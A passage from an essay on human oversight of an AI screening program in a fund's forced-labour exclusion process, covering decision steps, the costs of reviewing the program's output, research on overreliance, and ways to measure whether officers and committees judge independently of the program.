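Next, an ethics analyst applies the fund's standard, which excludes companies that contribute to forced labour and are likely to continue. The analyst sees the file and the program's list of the fund's earlier decisions under the same standard. The clothing company buys through an agent, so the analyst has to decide whether it "contributes". The analyst concludes that it does, because the company's own inspectors visited the factory twice and must have seen the locks. The record contains this reading of the word, the reasons for it, and the most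 similar earlier case that went the other way.

A committee of five then weighs the values. Selling would stop the fund profiting from the factory, but keeping the shares might let it press for the doors to be unlocked. The members see the analyst's finding but no score or recommendation from the program. They write down provisional votes, hear from the union, and read the model's arguments against selling and against keeping the shares. Three vote to exclude the company, and two would give it six months to change. The minutes record the votes before and after the discussion, with each member's reasons.

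Finally, the trustees decide in the fund's name. They see the reasons on both sides, agree with the majority, and sign. The day before the sale, a junior officer halts it because another factory nearby has almost the same name. The fund takes two days to confirm that it has the right factory, and records the stop and its result. After selling, the fund publishes the company's name, the standard, the reasons, the minority's view, what the program did, and how anyone can ask it to reopen the case. It leaves out anything that could identify the workers who talked to the union.

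### Is it worth the trouble?

This procedure is slow, but few cases need all of it. Even Norway's Council on Ethics recommended only 17 exclusions in 2025. The routine checks would take more time. In the earlier invented example, a fund had 483 flags to review. Getting a second opinion on 22 to 49 percent of them, at ten minutes each, would add 18 to 39 hours. A fund that can't spare the time could own fewer companies or admit that it doesn't check them properly.

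People's dislike of such measures is harder to dismiss, because a person who resents a step will probably do it badly. Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred the AI less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its mistakes. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not significantly lower on trust or preference. These ratings came from a short online task, so they are weak evidence of how people would feel about using these designs every day for a year. The forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought, so a fund that adopted them might mainly improve the officers who needed help least.

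A more serious objection is that officers could keep these records and still defer to the program. An officer can look at the program's verdict early, write down the same view and copy its reasons. An LLM can even write the officer's reasons for accepting the LLM's report, and those reasons will be well written. Huang and colleagues concede that a process can be auditable and still produce poor judgements. The fund therefore needs to check what people do when the program is wrong, as well as what they write.

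### Telling judgement from paperwork

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that existing reviews contain little detailed analysis of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, so the fund can't simply adopt an agreed set of indicators. But it can start with how often people overrule the program and how often they are right to. Suppose two funds each test their officers on 200 companies whose labour record they already know, and the program is wrong about 20 of them:

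| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Times officers overruled the program | 30 | 30 |
| Times they were right to | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong reports they accepted | 4 | 14 |
| Final accuracy | 91% | 81% |

The program alone would be right 90 percent of the time, so the officers raise accuracy slightly at Fund A and lower it a lot at Fund B, although they overrule the program equally often. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the program improves accuracy only if people are right more than half the time when they do it. A fund may still accept more false alarms to find more forced labour, but then it should count false alarms and missed cases separately.

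The fund could also track these things:

- officers' overreliance and underreliance rates
- how many sources they consult that the program didn't supply
- how well they do on practice cases without the program, and whether this changes over time
- how long the work takes, including checking and correcting the program's output
- how often people use the right to stop, and what the fund finds when they do

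*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends keeping similar records, including overrides, significant errors and the effects on people's abilities. Averages for the whole fund may hide large differences between officers. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's tendency to over-rely stayed stable during the study, and that only people who didn't over-rely did better with AI than either people or the AI alone. This is partly true by definition, since following wrong advice lowers accuracy, but it still suggests that the fund should look at each officer's results and use them for training. If it uses them for bonuses, officers may overrule the program just to look independent.

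These counts require a known right answer, which the committee's decisions lack, but the fund can test whether a recommendation changes the committee's votes. It could give the members practice cases after telling them that some recommendations will be false. Half of the members would see a recommendation to exclude the company and the other half a recommendation to keep it, with the same facts and arguments in both versions. If 70 percent vote to exclude when the program recommends exclusion and 40 percent do when it recommends keeping the company, the recommendation alone has moved the vote by 30 percentage points. Because the committee has only five members, the fund would need many such cases to be confident of the figure.
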